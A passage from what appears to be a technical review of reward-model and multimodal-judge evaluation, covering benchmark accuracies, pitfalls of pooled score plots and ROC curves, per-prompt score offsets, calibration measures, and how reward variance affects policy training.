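| Text to image | Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Text to image | Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| Editing | Gemini 3 Pro | 71.0% | 79.3% |
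| Interleaved | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.8% | 82.0% |
| Interleaved | GPT-5 | 69.4% | 82.1% |
| Reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | 78.7% | 79.8% |

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the differences between images. Two generators often differ in ability, which makes one image clearly better, while comparing two images from the same generator takes finer judgement.

A judge might also agree with people by recognizing which generator made an image. If people prefer generator A's image to generator B's 75% of the time, a judge that recognizes A's style and always picks A would be right on 75% of those pairs without assessing either image against the prompt. It would have to guess between two images from A. We can't tell from the published figures whether a judge is doing this or actually assessing the images, but it would help to report the accuracy of always choosing the generator with the better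 overall record as a simple baseline.

A policy's candidates all come from the same generator, so for best-of-N selection or training with an image policy, the relevant figure for Gemini 3 Pro is closer to 70.4% than to its overall 74.4%. The gap between same-generator and different-generator pairs is larger for weaker judges. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, is 21 points above chance on images from different generators but only 9 points above chance on images from the same one. The gap may have been wider before filtering, since the nine judges presumably agreed more often on pairs from different generators, and the filter would then have removed more of those pairs.

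Reasoning is an exception. Gemini 3 Pro does almost equally well whether the two responses come from the same model or from different models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does better when they come from the same model (70.5% against 65.4%). The labels for this task depend on whether the answer and the reasoning are correct, and two responses from one model can differ in correctness as much as responses from two models.

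Even the same-generator figure is only a rough guide for a new policy, because MMRB2 combines results from many generators. A developer who wants to rank one policy's outputs would do better to collect a few hundred human comparisons of those outputs.

### Older scorers on newer images

ImageReward agreed with about 65% of human choices on its own data in 2023. On MMRB2's text-to-image pairs it scored 54.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 57%, so it was barely better than guessing. Hu and colleagues tested several other scorers on the same pairs:

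| Scorer | Year | Backbone | Trained on human preferences? | Accuracy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 2021 | CLIP | No | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP | Yes | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | CLIP | Yes | 54.7% |
| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP | Yes | 58.6% |
| VQAScore | 2024 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 58.3% |
| UnifiedReward | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 60.2% |

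CLIP is an older model that measures how well an image matches a caption. VQAScore computes its score from the probabilities a vision-language model assigns to possible outputs, with no preference training.

Hu and colleagues suggest distribution shift as a plausible reason for the low scores, because several of these scorers learned from images made by much older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1. For example, a scorer that learned to penalize mangled hands would have little basis for choosing between two images with normal hands when the main difference is a misspelled sign.

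The table supports this only weakly. The newest scorers are at the top, but they also have larger and better backbones, so their advantage may have little to do with fresher training images. PickScore is as old as ImageReward but scored 4.6 points higher. It is only 1.6 points behind HPSv3, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 pairs.

It is also unclear how much preference training helps. Hu and colleagues credit it with a gain of 9.4 points, because UnifiedReward scored 59.8% and its backbone, prompted as a judge, scored 50.4%. But VQAScore reached 58.3% with the same backbone and no preference training, only 1.5 points below UnifiedReward. Most of the 9.4 points may therefore come from a better way of extracting a score from the backbone.

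ImageReward's drop from 65% to 54% also has several possible causes. MMRB2 uses newer generators, but it also has harder prompts and different annotators, and it leaves out easy pairs. A cleaner test would have the same people label images from old and new generators for the same prompts, without filtering out any pairs. If distribution shift is responsible, the old scorers should lose much more accuracy on the new images than prompted judges do.

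On edits of a single image, the specialized scorer EditReward did about as well as Qwen3-VL-32B used as a judge (67.2% versus 66.4%). EditReward has the same 7-billion-parameter backbone and was trained on preferences between edits. For text-to-image work, however, a developer with a recent generator shouldn't rely on a scorer from 2023 without testing it on fresh human labels, whatever the cause of the low scores.

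### Video and audio

MMRB2 contains no video or audio. For video, Yang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-average accuracy of 63.2% on the preference pairs in VideoRewardBench. On MR²Bench, the model picked the best of four answers 71.2% of the time for images but only 49.7% for video. The noisy labels on the video half probably account for some of the difference.

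Two separate works from 2025 and 2026 use the name Omni-RewardBench, one of them *Omni-Reward* by Jin and colleagues. Scores from the two can't be compared, so scores for models that handle still more modalities need careful labelling.

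## What can a plot of reward scores show?

Papers on reward models often support an accuracy figure with a plot, commonly a histogram of scores with all the chosen responses in one colour and all the rejected responses in another. Two well-separated humps don't prove that the model can tell good responses from bad ones, because the histogram puts responses to hundreds of different prompts on one axis, and the usual training method doesn't give scores for different prompts a common zero.

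### Why each prompt has its own zero

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on margins, so it stays the same when every score for one prompt moves by the same amount. That amount can be different for each prompt. Write s(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, where the prompt includes any image that comes with it, and add a number c(x) to every score for prompt x. The margin between a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ becomes

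s(x, y⁺) + c(x) − s(x, y⁻) − c(x)

and the two c(x) terms cancel. If one set of scores minimizes the loss on 1,000 prompts, so does any other set made by shifting each of the 1,000 prompts up or down independently.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), a text-only paper, derives the ideal scores for this kind of training. In its simplest case, the chosen response is the best of N samples from a language model and the rejected one is a separate sample from the same model. With unlimited data, a response's ideal score is log R + c(x), where R is its probability of appearing as the chosen response divided by its probability of appearing as the rejected one, and c(x) can be any function of the prompt x. A response with an R of 4 would score 1.39 + c(x).

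Pukdee and colleagues constrain the scores by requiring their average over all prompts and responses to be zero. This fixes the overall average but not the offset for each prompt. For example, raising every score for one prompt by 5 and lowering every score for an equally common prompt by 5 leaves the average at zero. Fixing every offset would require a separate constraint for each prompt.

A trained model's offsets are by-products of what it learned from the margins. For example, if longer answers tended to win in the training pairs, the model may have learned to reward length. Answers to a question that needs a long explanation will then tend to outscore answers to a yes-or-no question, regardless of quality.

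Some training methods do give different prompts' scores a common zero point. Li, Fan and colleagues process eight pairs at a time and compare each of the eight chosen responses with all eight rejected ones, so 56 of the 64 comparisons involve two different pairs. When those pairs have different prompts, the offsets between the prompts' scores don't cancel. If two prompts each have a margin of 1 but their scores are offset by 10 points, the average loss on the two comparisons between them is 0.76 with the paper's scaling, compared with 0.64 if there is no offset. According to their analysis, the comparisons across pairs leave only one constant free for the whole dataset.

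This gives the scores a common scale, but not necessarily one of quality, because nobody judged whether the real caption of one photograph is better than an altered caption of another. Li, Fan and colleagues point out that the ideal score measures how different a response looks from an altered caption and has no term for how wrong the response is.

### Pooled histograms and ROC curves

Differences in score level between prompts can make a reward model look useless in a plot even when it ranks every pair correctly. Suppose there are several prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. The rejected responses score 10, 20, 30 and so on, and each chosen response scores 1 point more than the rejected response to the same prompt. The model has ranked every pair correctly, but the chosen and rejected scores cover almost the same range.

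A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of chosen responses that score above a cutoff against the share of rejected responses that do, as the cutoff varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly drawn chosen response outscores a randomly drawn rejected one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate chosen responses from rejected ones.

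In this example there are n² ways to combine a chosen response with a rejected one. The chosen response has the higher score if its prompt has the higher offset, which accounts for n(n − 1)/2 combinations, or if both responses belong to the same prompt, which adds another n. The AUC is therefore

(n(n − 1)/2 + n) / n² = (n + 1) / (2n)

A model that reverses every pair ranks the n same-prompt combinations wrongly and has an AUC of (n − 1)/(2n). With 100 prompts, the perfect ranker has an AUC of 0.505 and the fully reversed one 0.495. The two models would have identical histograms if the bins were 10 points wide and started at 10.

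Pooling can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a scorer might give the chosen response 2,000 and the rejected one −2,000 on each of 50 prompts. On another 50, with offsets of 10 as before, it might score the chosen response 1 point below the rejected one. It would rank half the pairs correctly, the same as chance, but its pooled AUC would be 0.87.

| Scorer, on 100 prompts | Pairwise accuracy | Pooled AUC |
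|---|---|---|
| Right on every prompt, by 1 point | 100% | 0.505 |
| Wrong on every prompt, by 1 point | 0% | 0.495 |
| Right on 50 by 4,000 points, wrong on 50 by 1 point | 50% | 0.87 |

The ambiguity in these extreme cases also appears in ordinary histograms. Pukdee and colleagues give average scores for pairs of test answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each pair consists of a randomly picked correct answer (chosen) and the highest-scoring incorrect one (rejected). The chosen answers average about 25 and the rejected ones about 15.

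Histograms of the chosen and rejected answers' scores don't show how often the chosen answer scores higher, because they don't record which scores belong to the same problem. Suppose both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the chosen answers average 10 points more, so the histograms overlap heavily. If the two scores for a problem are unrelated, the chosen answer scores higher in 76% of pairs. If they have a correlation of 0.9, because some problems attract high scores whatever the answer, it scores higher in almost 99%. The two histograms are the same in both cases.

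The same limitation weakens the plots that Pukdee and colleagues use to explain their results. Their theory predicts that a reward model will separate two responses to a prompt more easily if many training samples for that prompt fall between them in quality. They tested this by changing how often low-, middle- and high-scoring responses appeared in the training data, then compared the score distributions behind their best and worst reward models. But the prediction is about the distribution for each prompt, and the distribution for a whole dataset could keep its shape while those for individual prompts changed. Their accuracy results are better evidence. On safety prompts, for instance, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy the most, and adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it.

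Pooled plots are the right choice when a developer will apply one cutoff to every prompt, for example to remove poor images from a training set. An offset between prompts then causes errors, because the filter removes nearly all the images for one prompt and keeps nearly all of them for another. These errors affect a pooled ROC curve but not pairwise accuracy.

### Evidence that score ranges depend on the prompt

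Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and plotted the scores for each prompt. They scored the images with ICT, which mostly measures how well an image matches its text. Both the range of scores and the highest score varied between prompts. ICT still agreed with human preferences 87.6% of the time on the datasets they used, so a scorer can evidently order pairs well even when its range of scores changes with the prompt.

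Some of the variation between prompts may reflect real differences in image quality. A generator that draws cats well may fail at a street sign with six words on it, and the sign should then score lower. Scores alone can't distinguish this from an arbitrary offset. The developer would need people to rate images from different prompts on a common scale, and could then check whether prompts with higher scores also have higher ratings. Ba and colleagues treat the highest scores as evidence of an upper bound for each prompt, but the highest of 50 scores is only the best result from one generator in 50 tries.

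Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, ran into the problem while choosing a scorer to filter images for Southeast Asian training data. They had human ratings of images from the region, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and wanted to compare them with the scores of four reward models. They decided that direct comparison was unreliable because the range of ImageReward-style scores changes from one dataset to another. Instead, they drew 500 random pairs of images in which people had rated one higher, and counted how often each model also scored that one higher:

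| Reward model | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 39.4% |
| HPSv2 | 38.4% |
| VisionReward-Image | 46.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 44.2% |

With pairs, human and model scores don't have to be on the same scale. Pairing removes prompt offsets only if both images in a pair are for the same prompt, and the described sampling doesn't require that. If the pairs mix prompts, these percentages are closer to a pooled AUC than to pairwise accuracy.

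Random offsets would pull agreement towards 50%, not below it. With 500 pairs, the interval is about 4.4 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any result except VisionReward-Image's. Either these models systematically give higher scores to images that the region's raters marked down, or something went wrong in the comparison. Ties could explain some of UnifiedReward's shortfall, since a pair counts as agreement only if the preferred image scores strictly higher.

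Cahyawijaya and colleagues then chose UnifiedReward, partly because it runs faster, and kept data that it scored 3 or above. This single absolute cutoff depends on the model's scoring scale, which they had avoided relying on in the test.

### Recognizing where a response came from

A scorer can separate the two colours by identifying where each response came from, just as a judge can agree with people by identifying an image's generator. In many datasets, people or a stronger model wrote most of the chosen responses, and a weaker model wrote most of the rejected ones.

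A text-only experiment gives an idea of how large this effect can be. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell model answers written by GPT-5.1 from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, and used its output as a reward. Its inputs are eight features of each answer: ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions and the length. The classifier's pooled AUC on held-out answers was 0.875.

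In a control, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the special instructions used for the model answers and one with neutral instructions. The AUC fell to 0.676, so more than half of the separation above chance disappeared. Some of that drop may come from a smaller real difference in quality rather than the loss of clues to the source, because a neutral answer from GPT-5.1 is probably better than one from GPT-OSS-20B.

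The score was only modestly useful for choosing among one model's answers. Wiliński and colleagues took 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each prompt and had a judge compare the highest-scoring one with another picked at random. The highest-scoring answer won 58.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The researchers suggest the 16 answers were too alike for selection to help much, which may well be part of the reason. This reward is designed to classify an answer's source, so a reward model trained on human preferences may have less of this problem.

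Li, Fan and colleagues trained a scoring head to prefer human captions to a model's own captions of the same images. It got 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and whenever they used it to choose among a model's captions, it picked ones with more hallucinations. They trained another head to tell an image's real caption from the caption of a different image. It reached 99% accuracy on that task, so a histogram of those pairs' margins would have looked very good, but it did worse on the benchmark than the backbone did before any training.

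For this reason, a plot should show pairs from the same generator separately. If the gap in scores largely disappears for those pairs, the full plot mostly shows differences between sources. Some of those differences may be real differences in quality, but the plot is still poor evidence for best-of-N selection.

### Margins and per-prompt plots

Subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score in each pair removes the offsets the two scores share. In a histogram of these margins, the fraction of the area to the right of zero is the pairwise accuracy. The histogram also shows how many pairs the model barely separates and whether it has a tail of large errors, which can't be read from the accuracy alone.

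A mean margin is a poor substitute for the histogram. Margins of +10, −1, −1 and −1 average +1.75, although the model is wrong on three of the four pairs. The distance between the average chosen and average rejected scores in a pooled histogram has the same limitation, because it equals the mean margin when there is one pair per prompt. If each GSM8K problem supplied one pair, the averages of 15 and 25 imply a mean margin of about 10, but they don't determine the model's accuracy.

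Prompts with many ranked responses can dominate a histogram of margins. In the ImageReward data, annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt. Four images make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so a nine-image prompt counts six times as much as a four-image prompt unless the plot weights every prompt equally. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their accuracy results by averaging by prompt.

Comparing the widths of two models' histograms is also risky, because a wider histogram may just mean that the model was trained on pairs constructed differently. Pukdee and colleagues show that, in their simplest case, the ideal margin between the same two responses grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of samples behind each chosen response.

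Per-prompt dot plots keep more of the information. Each prompt gets its own row, with a dot for every response placed at its score and coloured by its human rank. The reader can see the order within each row, and which rows sit far to one side or have tightly bunched dots. The plot by Ba and colleagues is similar but omits human ranks, so it can show score ranges but not whether the order is correct. A page has room for perhaps 20 or 30 rows, which is too few to estimate accuracy precisely.

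Xu and colleagues published an early plot of scores for a single prompt, which described a mountain landscape. They used an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, 40 in this case. They ran it from several random starting points and plotted ImageReward's score for the final image predicted at each step. All the scores were low up to step 15, and the high-scoring and low-scoring runs were generally distinguishable from step 30. Based on this finding, they designed a training method that uses scores from the last ten steps.

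Every curve belongs to the same prompt, so a per-prompt offset can't have produced the gaps between them. The plot supports the claim that ImageReward separates these images before they are finished. It doesn't show whether people would rank the images in the same order, or whether the same pattern would appear for prompts other than this landscape.

### Average scores by generator

If all generators answer the same prompts equally often, prompt offsets add the same amount to each generator's average score, so they don't affect the differences between averages. This helps to explain how ImageReward's average scores could rank six generators in the same order as people did, even if its scores for different prompts have no common zero.

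The human ranking and the average scores are not directly comparable, because they cover different sets of images. For the human ranking, Xu and colleagues first picked the best of ten images from each generator for each prompt, and annotators compared only those. The average scores cover 1,000 images per generator, including the bad ones, so an erratic generator could do well in the human comparison and poorly on the average. The top two generators' averages were also close (0.261 and 0.246), and the difference needs a confidence interval before anyone relies on it.

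Averages from different sets of prompts are harder to compare. DALL-E 2 averaged 0.21 on prompts from users and 0.54 on captions from a standard image dataset. The captions may have higher offsets, so the increase doesn't show that DALL-E 2 made better images for them. But another generator, Openjourney, fell from 0.26 to −0.05 on the same two sets. Offsets affect both generators equally, so they can't explain why DALL-E 2 gained about 0.6 points relative to Openjourney.

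Rescaling each generator's scores separately removes the differences between generators that the plot is meant to show. In a box plot of the same six generators, Xu and colleagues rescaled each generator's scores to run from 0 to 1, using its own lowest and highest score, and left out the outliers. A generator with scores from −2 to 2 and a median of 0 would get a rescaled median of 0.5, as would one with scores from −2 to −1 and a median of −1.5. The rescaled medians roughly followed the human ranking, but they don't show which generator is better, because each one only gives the position of a generator's typical image within that generator's own range.

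Xu and colleagues also note that ImageReward's boxes are much taller than CLIP's, and conclude that ImageReward distinguishes better between individual images. But tall boxes only show that the scores are spread out relative to their extremes. Random scores would also produce tall boxes, and so would differences in average score between prompts, because each box mixes images from many prompts. The paper's accuracy results, 65.1% for ImageReward and 54.8% for CLIP, support the conclusion far better.

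A fair average score can hide many images that got worse. When training an image generator, Ba and colleagues therefore also measure the share of images that every scorer rates above the baseline. With their method, this share was 48.0% for two scorers and 17.1% for four.

### Example galleries

A gallery shows the responses themselves, often with their scores or in ranked order. The first figure in *ImageReward* shows the images that different scorers ranked first out of 64 for the same prompts. Readers can check whether ImageReward's choices match the prompts and look good, which they can't do with a histogram. The figure supports the claim that ImageReward can find a good image among 64, but it doesn't show how often it does so unless the prompts were a random sample.

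In a separate test, Xu and colleagues had annotators compare ImageReward's top choices from 9, 25 or 64 images with those of other methods. ImageReward won 77.1% of the time against random selection, so its choices did no better than random ones in nearly a quarter of cases. A few attractive examples wouldn't have shown how often that happens.

Developers who pick a figure's examples by hand can almost certainly make their scorer look good. If a scorer orders responses correctly on 60% of 200 prompts, its developer has about 120 successes to choose from. If ten prompts were drawn at random, the scorer would get all of them right only 0.6% of the time. Even a random sample is weak evidence when it's small. Ten examples without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, and 30 without an error are compatible with a rate as high as about 10%.

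Some galleries show the highest- and lowest-scoring images in a whole dataset, so score offsets between prompts affect which images appear. If most of the top 20 come from two or three prompts, the gallery may reflect which prompts get higher scores regardless of image quality.

### How to plot reward scores

Suppose a developer has 500 prompts, each with four responses that people have ranked from best to worst.

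The first plot should use centred scores, meaning each response's score minus the average for its prompt. The three answers about the car average 2.56, so their centred scores are 3.20, 2.20 and −5.40. A box plot with one box for each human rank then shows whether scores fall as the ranking gets worse. It's better to leave out the further step GRPO takes, dividing by the standard deviation of the prompt's scores, because that hides how far apart the scores are.

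A centred score only shows how a response compares with the others for the same prompt, so if all four are terrible, the least terrible one still gets a positive score. An AUC calculated from centred scores is also a different measure from pairwise accuracy. For the margins of +10, −1, −1 and −1, the AUC would be 0.44, while the accuracy is 25%.

The second plot is a histogram of margins with a line at zero. Four responses give six margins per prompt. The best response is usually much easier to tell from the worst than from the second-best, so it helps to plot those two comparisons separately. Each histogram should show its median and the share of margins above zero, with an interval from resampling whole prompts. For one margin per prompt and an accuracy of 75%, that interval would be about 3.8 percentage points either way. Pairs of responses from the same generator need their own histogram.

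The third is a dot plot of about 20 prompts, with the responses printed alongside. The developer should draw these prompts at random before looking at any scores, and publish the random seed so others can repeat the draw. A separate gallery can show the pairs with the most negative margins, captioned as the worst errors in the set. Some of these pairs may be mislabelled, so someone should look at the image and both responses before counting them as model errors.

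## What does the size of a score difference mean?

Suppose a reward model scores one pair of answers 3 points apart and another pair 0.1 points apart. If the first preference is more likely to be right, a developer can trust preferences with large score differences and send the rest to human reviewers. Otherwise, the size of the difference doesn't help the developer decide which preferences to trust. Size also matters in training, because it can affect how strongly the policy moves towards the higher-scoring response. Both uses compare responses to the same prompt, since scores for different prompts may have different zero points.

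### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a 1-point score difference implies 73% confidence that people prefer the higher-scoring response. A reward model is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so it should be right on about 73% of these pairs. The test has to use the absolute score difference, because someone using the model doesn't know which response people prefer, so confidence runs from 50% to 100%.

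A reliability diagram groups pairs into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In this invented example, each bin has 200 pairs:

| Confidence range | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 60–70% | 65% | 61% | 4 points |
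| 70–80% | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| 80–90% | 85% | 74% | 11 points |
| 90–100% | 96% | 84% | 12 points |

The model is right more often when it is more confident, but its confidence rises too fast. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the pairs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. The ECE in the example is 7.2%.

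Platt scaling corrects this kind of error by fitting a logistic curve to the score differences. For a difference d, the corrected confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−(ad + b)))

The developer fits a and b on one set of labelled pairs and measures the ECE on another. b should be 0 for pairs of responses, because a score difference of 0 gives no reason to favour either response. In the example, setting a to 0.6 and b to 0 reduces the ECE to about 1.4%. Accuracy doesn't change, because the same response still scores higher in every pair.

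A low ECE doesn't guarantee that score differences are useful. The example model is right on 68% of pairs. If it had 68% confidence in every pair, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from the scores which pairs to trust. Platt scaling can produce something close to this by making the parameter *a* very small. On the other hand, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 2.2% on a sample this size, because each bin's accuracy varies by chance.

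An accuracy-coverage curve tests more directly whether the size of a score difference is useful. It plots accuracy on the pairs whose score difference exceeds a threshold against the share of pairs that remain. In the example, accuracy is 68% on all pairs, 79% on the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences and 84% on the top 20%.

### Calibration of text reward models

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a text-only reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations with chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and rated the user's reaction on a four-level scale from rejection to satisfaction. The reward model predicts the probability that the user's reaction exceeds each level, and its score is the expected level, from 1 to 4. A 1-point difference therefore corresponds to one level of predicted user feedback, a definite meaning that a 1-point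 difference in Bradley-Terry scores lacks.

They tested its calibration on the Normal level of RM-Bench, a set of text preference pairs. After Platt scaling on half of the data, the expected calibration error on the other half was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Accuracy was 87% on the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, which made up about half of the set. Overall accuracy was 77% or 78%, depending on the model's size, so accuracy on the remaining pairs must have been about 67% to 70%.

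Peng and colleagues suggest that the training method promotes good calibration because its scores come directly from probabilities. Their ECE can't confirm this, because Platt scaling refits the confidence whatever the scores originally meant. The fit may also fail on other data. The larger model's accuracy falls from 78.4% on the Normal level to 69.7% on the Hard level, which tests resistance to superficial cues such as length and style. Confidence fitted on Normal pairs would be too high on Hard ones unless the score differences shrank to match the lower accuracy.

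An earlier text-only study measured what happens when the inputs change. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model that had learned from English summaries and translated its test prompts, its test responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They used the raw Bradley-Terry confidence:

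| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses did far more damage than translating the prompts, lowering the model's accuracy by almost 7 points. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence barely fell, from about 87% on the English pairs to 86% on the pairs with translated responses.

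LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the responses at random. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This improvement means little, because there is hardly any reason to prefer one nearly random response over another, and a model with 50% accuracy and 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated even though it can't tell which response is better. The paper acknowledges that the original labels may not even apply to such text.

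One measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs uses the level of the two scores instead of their difference. It is low when either score is high, and it separated translated responses from English ones with an AUC of only 0.73. It also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores, which may limit how well it can work.

A small difference can have two causes. People may disagree about which response is better, or the model may have been trained on too few responses of that kind. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, handles the second cause by adding upper and lower bounds to each score. A 1-point difference would then count as a firmer preference if the bounds were narrow than if they were wide. The bounds need to be checked against human labels as much as the scores do.

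### Calibration with images and video

Few published studies test whether a multimodal reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. Much related work builds uncertainty into the model and then reports how often the model ranks pairs of responses correctly.

*HPSv3* (2025) allows for inconsistent annotators by predicting a bell curve for each image, with a mean and a standard deviation. If two images' curves are independent and their means differ by 1, the image with the higher mean wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% when both are 2. *EditReward* (2025) extends the method to edited images, with a separate curve for each aspect of quality. Curves represent confidence more flexibly than single scores, but they can still overstate it if they are too narrow, as single scores do when the difference between them is too large.

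*Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to a calibration test. It compares its image scorer's confidence with people's and reports separate results for the lowest and highest confidence bins. The scorer's pairwise accuracy averages 70.7% on four image benchmarks, against 70.2% for another scorer with the same backbone, so any benefit from modelling uncertainty would have to appear mainly in the confidence results.

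Human disagreement limits how confident a multimodal scorer should be. In *AVENUE* (2026), a test of audio-video editing, people agreed with each other on 71.1% of pairs. Ignoring ties, even the best possible predictor of one person's choice would be right on at most about 82% of the test's pairs, so a scorer with an average confidence of 95% on them would be overconfident. The 99.98% confidence implied by the scores of the two car answers is plausible only because one answer names the wrong car.

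*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image is a good match for its prompt. It trains the model with a Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between two such probabilities. This preserved more of the model's visual reasoning than a standard scoring head did, but it predicted preferences less well. That may be partly because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, which caps the implied confidence in any preference at 73%. The loss therefore still penalizes pairs that the model has already separated as far as it can.

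*VL-Calibration* (2026) and *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are about a vision-language model's confidence in its own answers. For text, *TAMING OVERCONFIDENCE IN LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "reward calibration" to mean changing rewards so that a policy states high confidence only when its answer is good. None of this work measures whether a preference is more reliable when the score difference is larger.

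### Scores plotted against ranks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated" in another sense. A response's calibrated reward is the share of the policy's own responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting as half. A response that outscores 80 out of 100 others has a calibrated reward of 0.8, whether it beats them by 5 points or 0.005.

Balashankar and colleagues took 10 random prompts from a set of text conversations, generated 100 responses to each and plotted every response's score against its rank. If the reward model were perfectly calibrated in their sense, the points for each prompt would lie on a straight diagonal line. For most prompts the points departed from the line, by amounts that varied from prompt to prompt. The researchers conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated.

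The plot contains no human labels, so it can't show whether a score difference predicts the right preference. A scorer that ranked every response in the opposite order from people could still produce a perfect diagonal. A scorer with accurate Bradley-Terry confidence would also depart from the diagonal whenever the responses' scores weren't evenly spread. Cubing every score would bend the curve but leave the ranking unchanged.

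The plot shows how the scores are spaced. A curve that is flat for most of its length and then steep means that most responses have nearly the same score and a few score much higher. Converting scores to ranks removes these differences in spacing, so every prompt's rewards cover the same range during training. With 100 sampled responses per prompt, there is a 95% probability that the estimated rank of any response is within about 14 percentage points of its true value.

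This conversion worked well in the paper's text experiments, where a larger reward model decided which responses won. For a given amount of change in the policy, it gave better win rates than the alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and about the same on summaries. A further transformation designed for best-of-4 selection raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, compared with the best alternative. But ranks discard the size of the differences, so 100 almost identical responses get the same range of rewards as 100 very different ones.

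### Low variance and slow learning

Even when the order is right, the size of the differences can determine how quickly a policy learns. Suppose a policy gives response A half of the time and response B the other half, and the reward model correctly scores A higher. Basic policy-gradient training raises the log-odds of A at a rate proportional to

probability of A × probability of B × score difference

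With a difference of 1 point, this is 0.25. With a difference of 0.01, it is 0.0025, so learning starts out 100 times slower, even though the reward model's accuracy is 100% in both cases.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version for language models. Their key quantity is reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score for its prompt, over responses sampled from the policy. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses to the same prompt. Because multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, they put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

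Their first theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the policy's average reward by a fixed amount, whether the reward is the model's score or the true quality. This minimum is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum is 10 times longer. Low variance makes the training objective almost flat, so the gradient is small. It also makes the higher derivatives small, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly during training.

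High accuracy doesn't prevent this. A reward model can put every response in the right order but give almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, with large score differences only for responses the policy almost never gives. Training with it can be arbitrarily slow. Another model might get nearly all the pairs wrong but give one good response a much higher score than everything else, and the policy would quickly learn to produce that response. This second theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

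For best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

### Evidence from language-model training

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, Pythia, with several text reward models. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true human preferences. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate by definition.

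| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training prompts with policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Original ArmoRM scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

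Training with the compressed model raised true quality, as measured by ArmoRM, much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the less accurate models even gave better results than ArmoRM's original scores. With longer training, the less accurate models stopped improving true quality sooner, and true quality sometimes fell.

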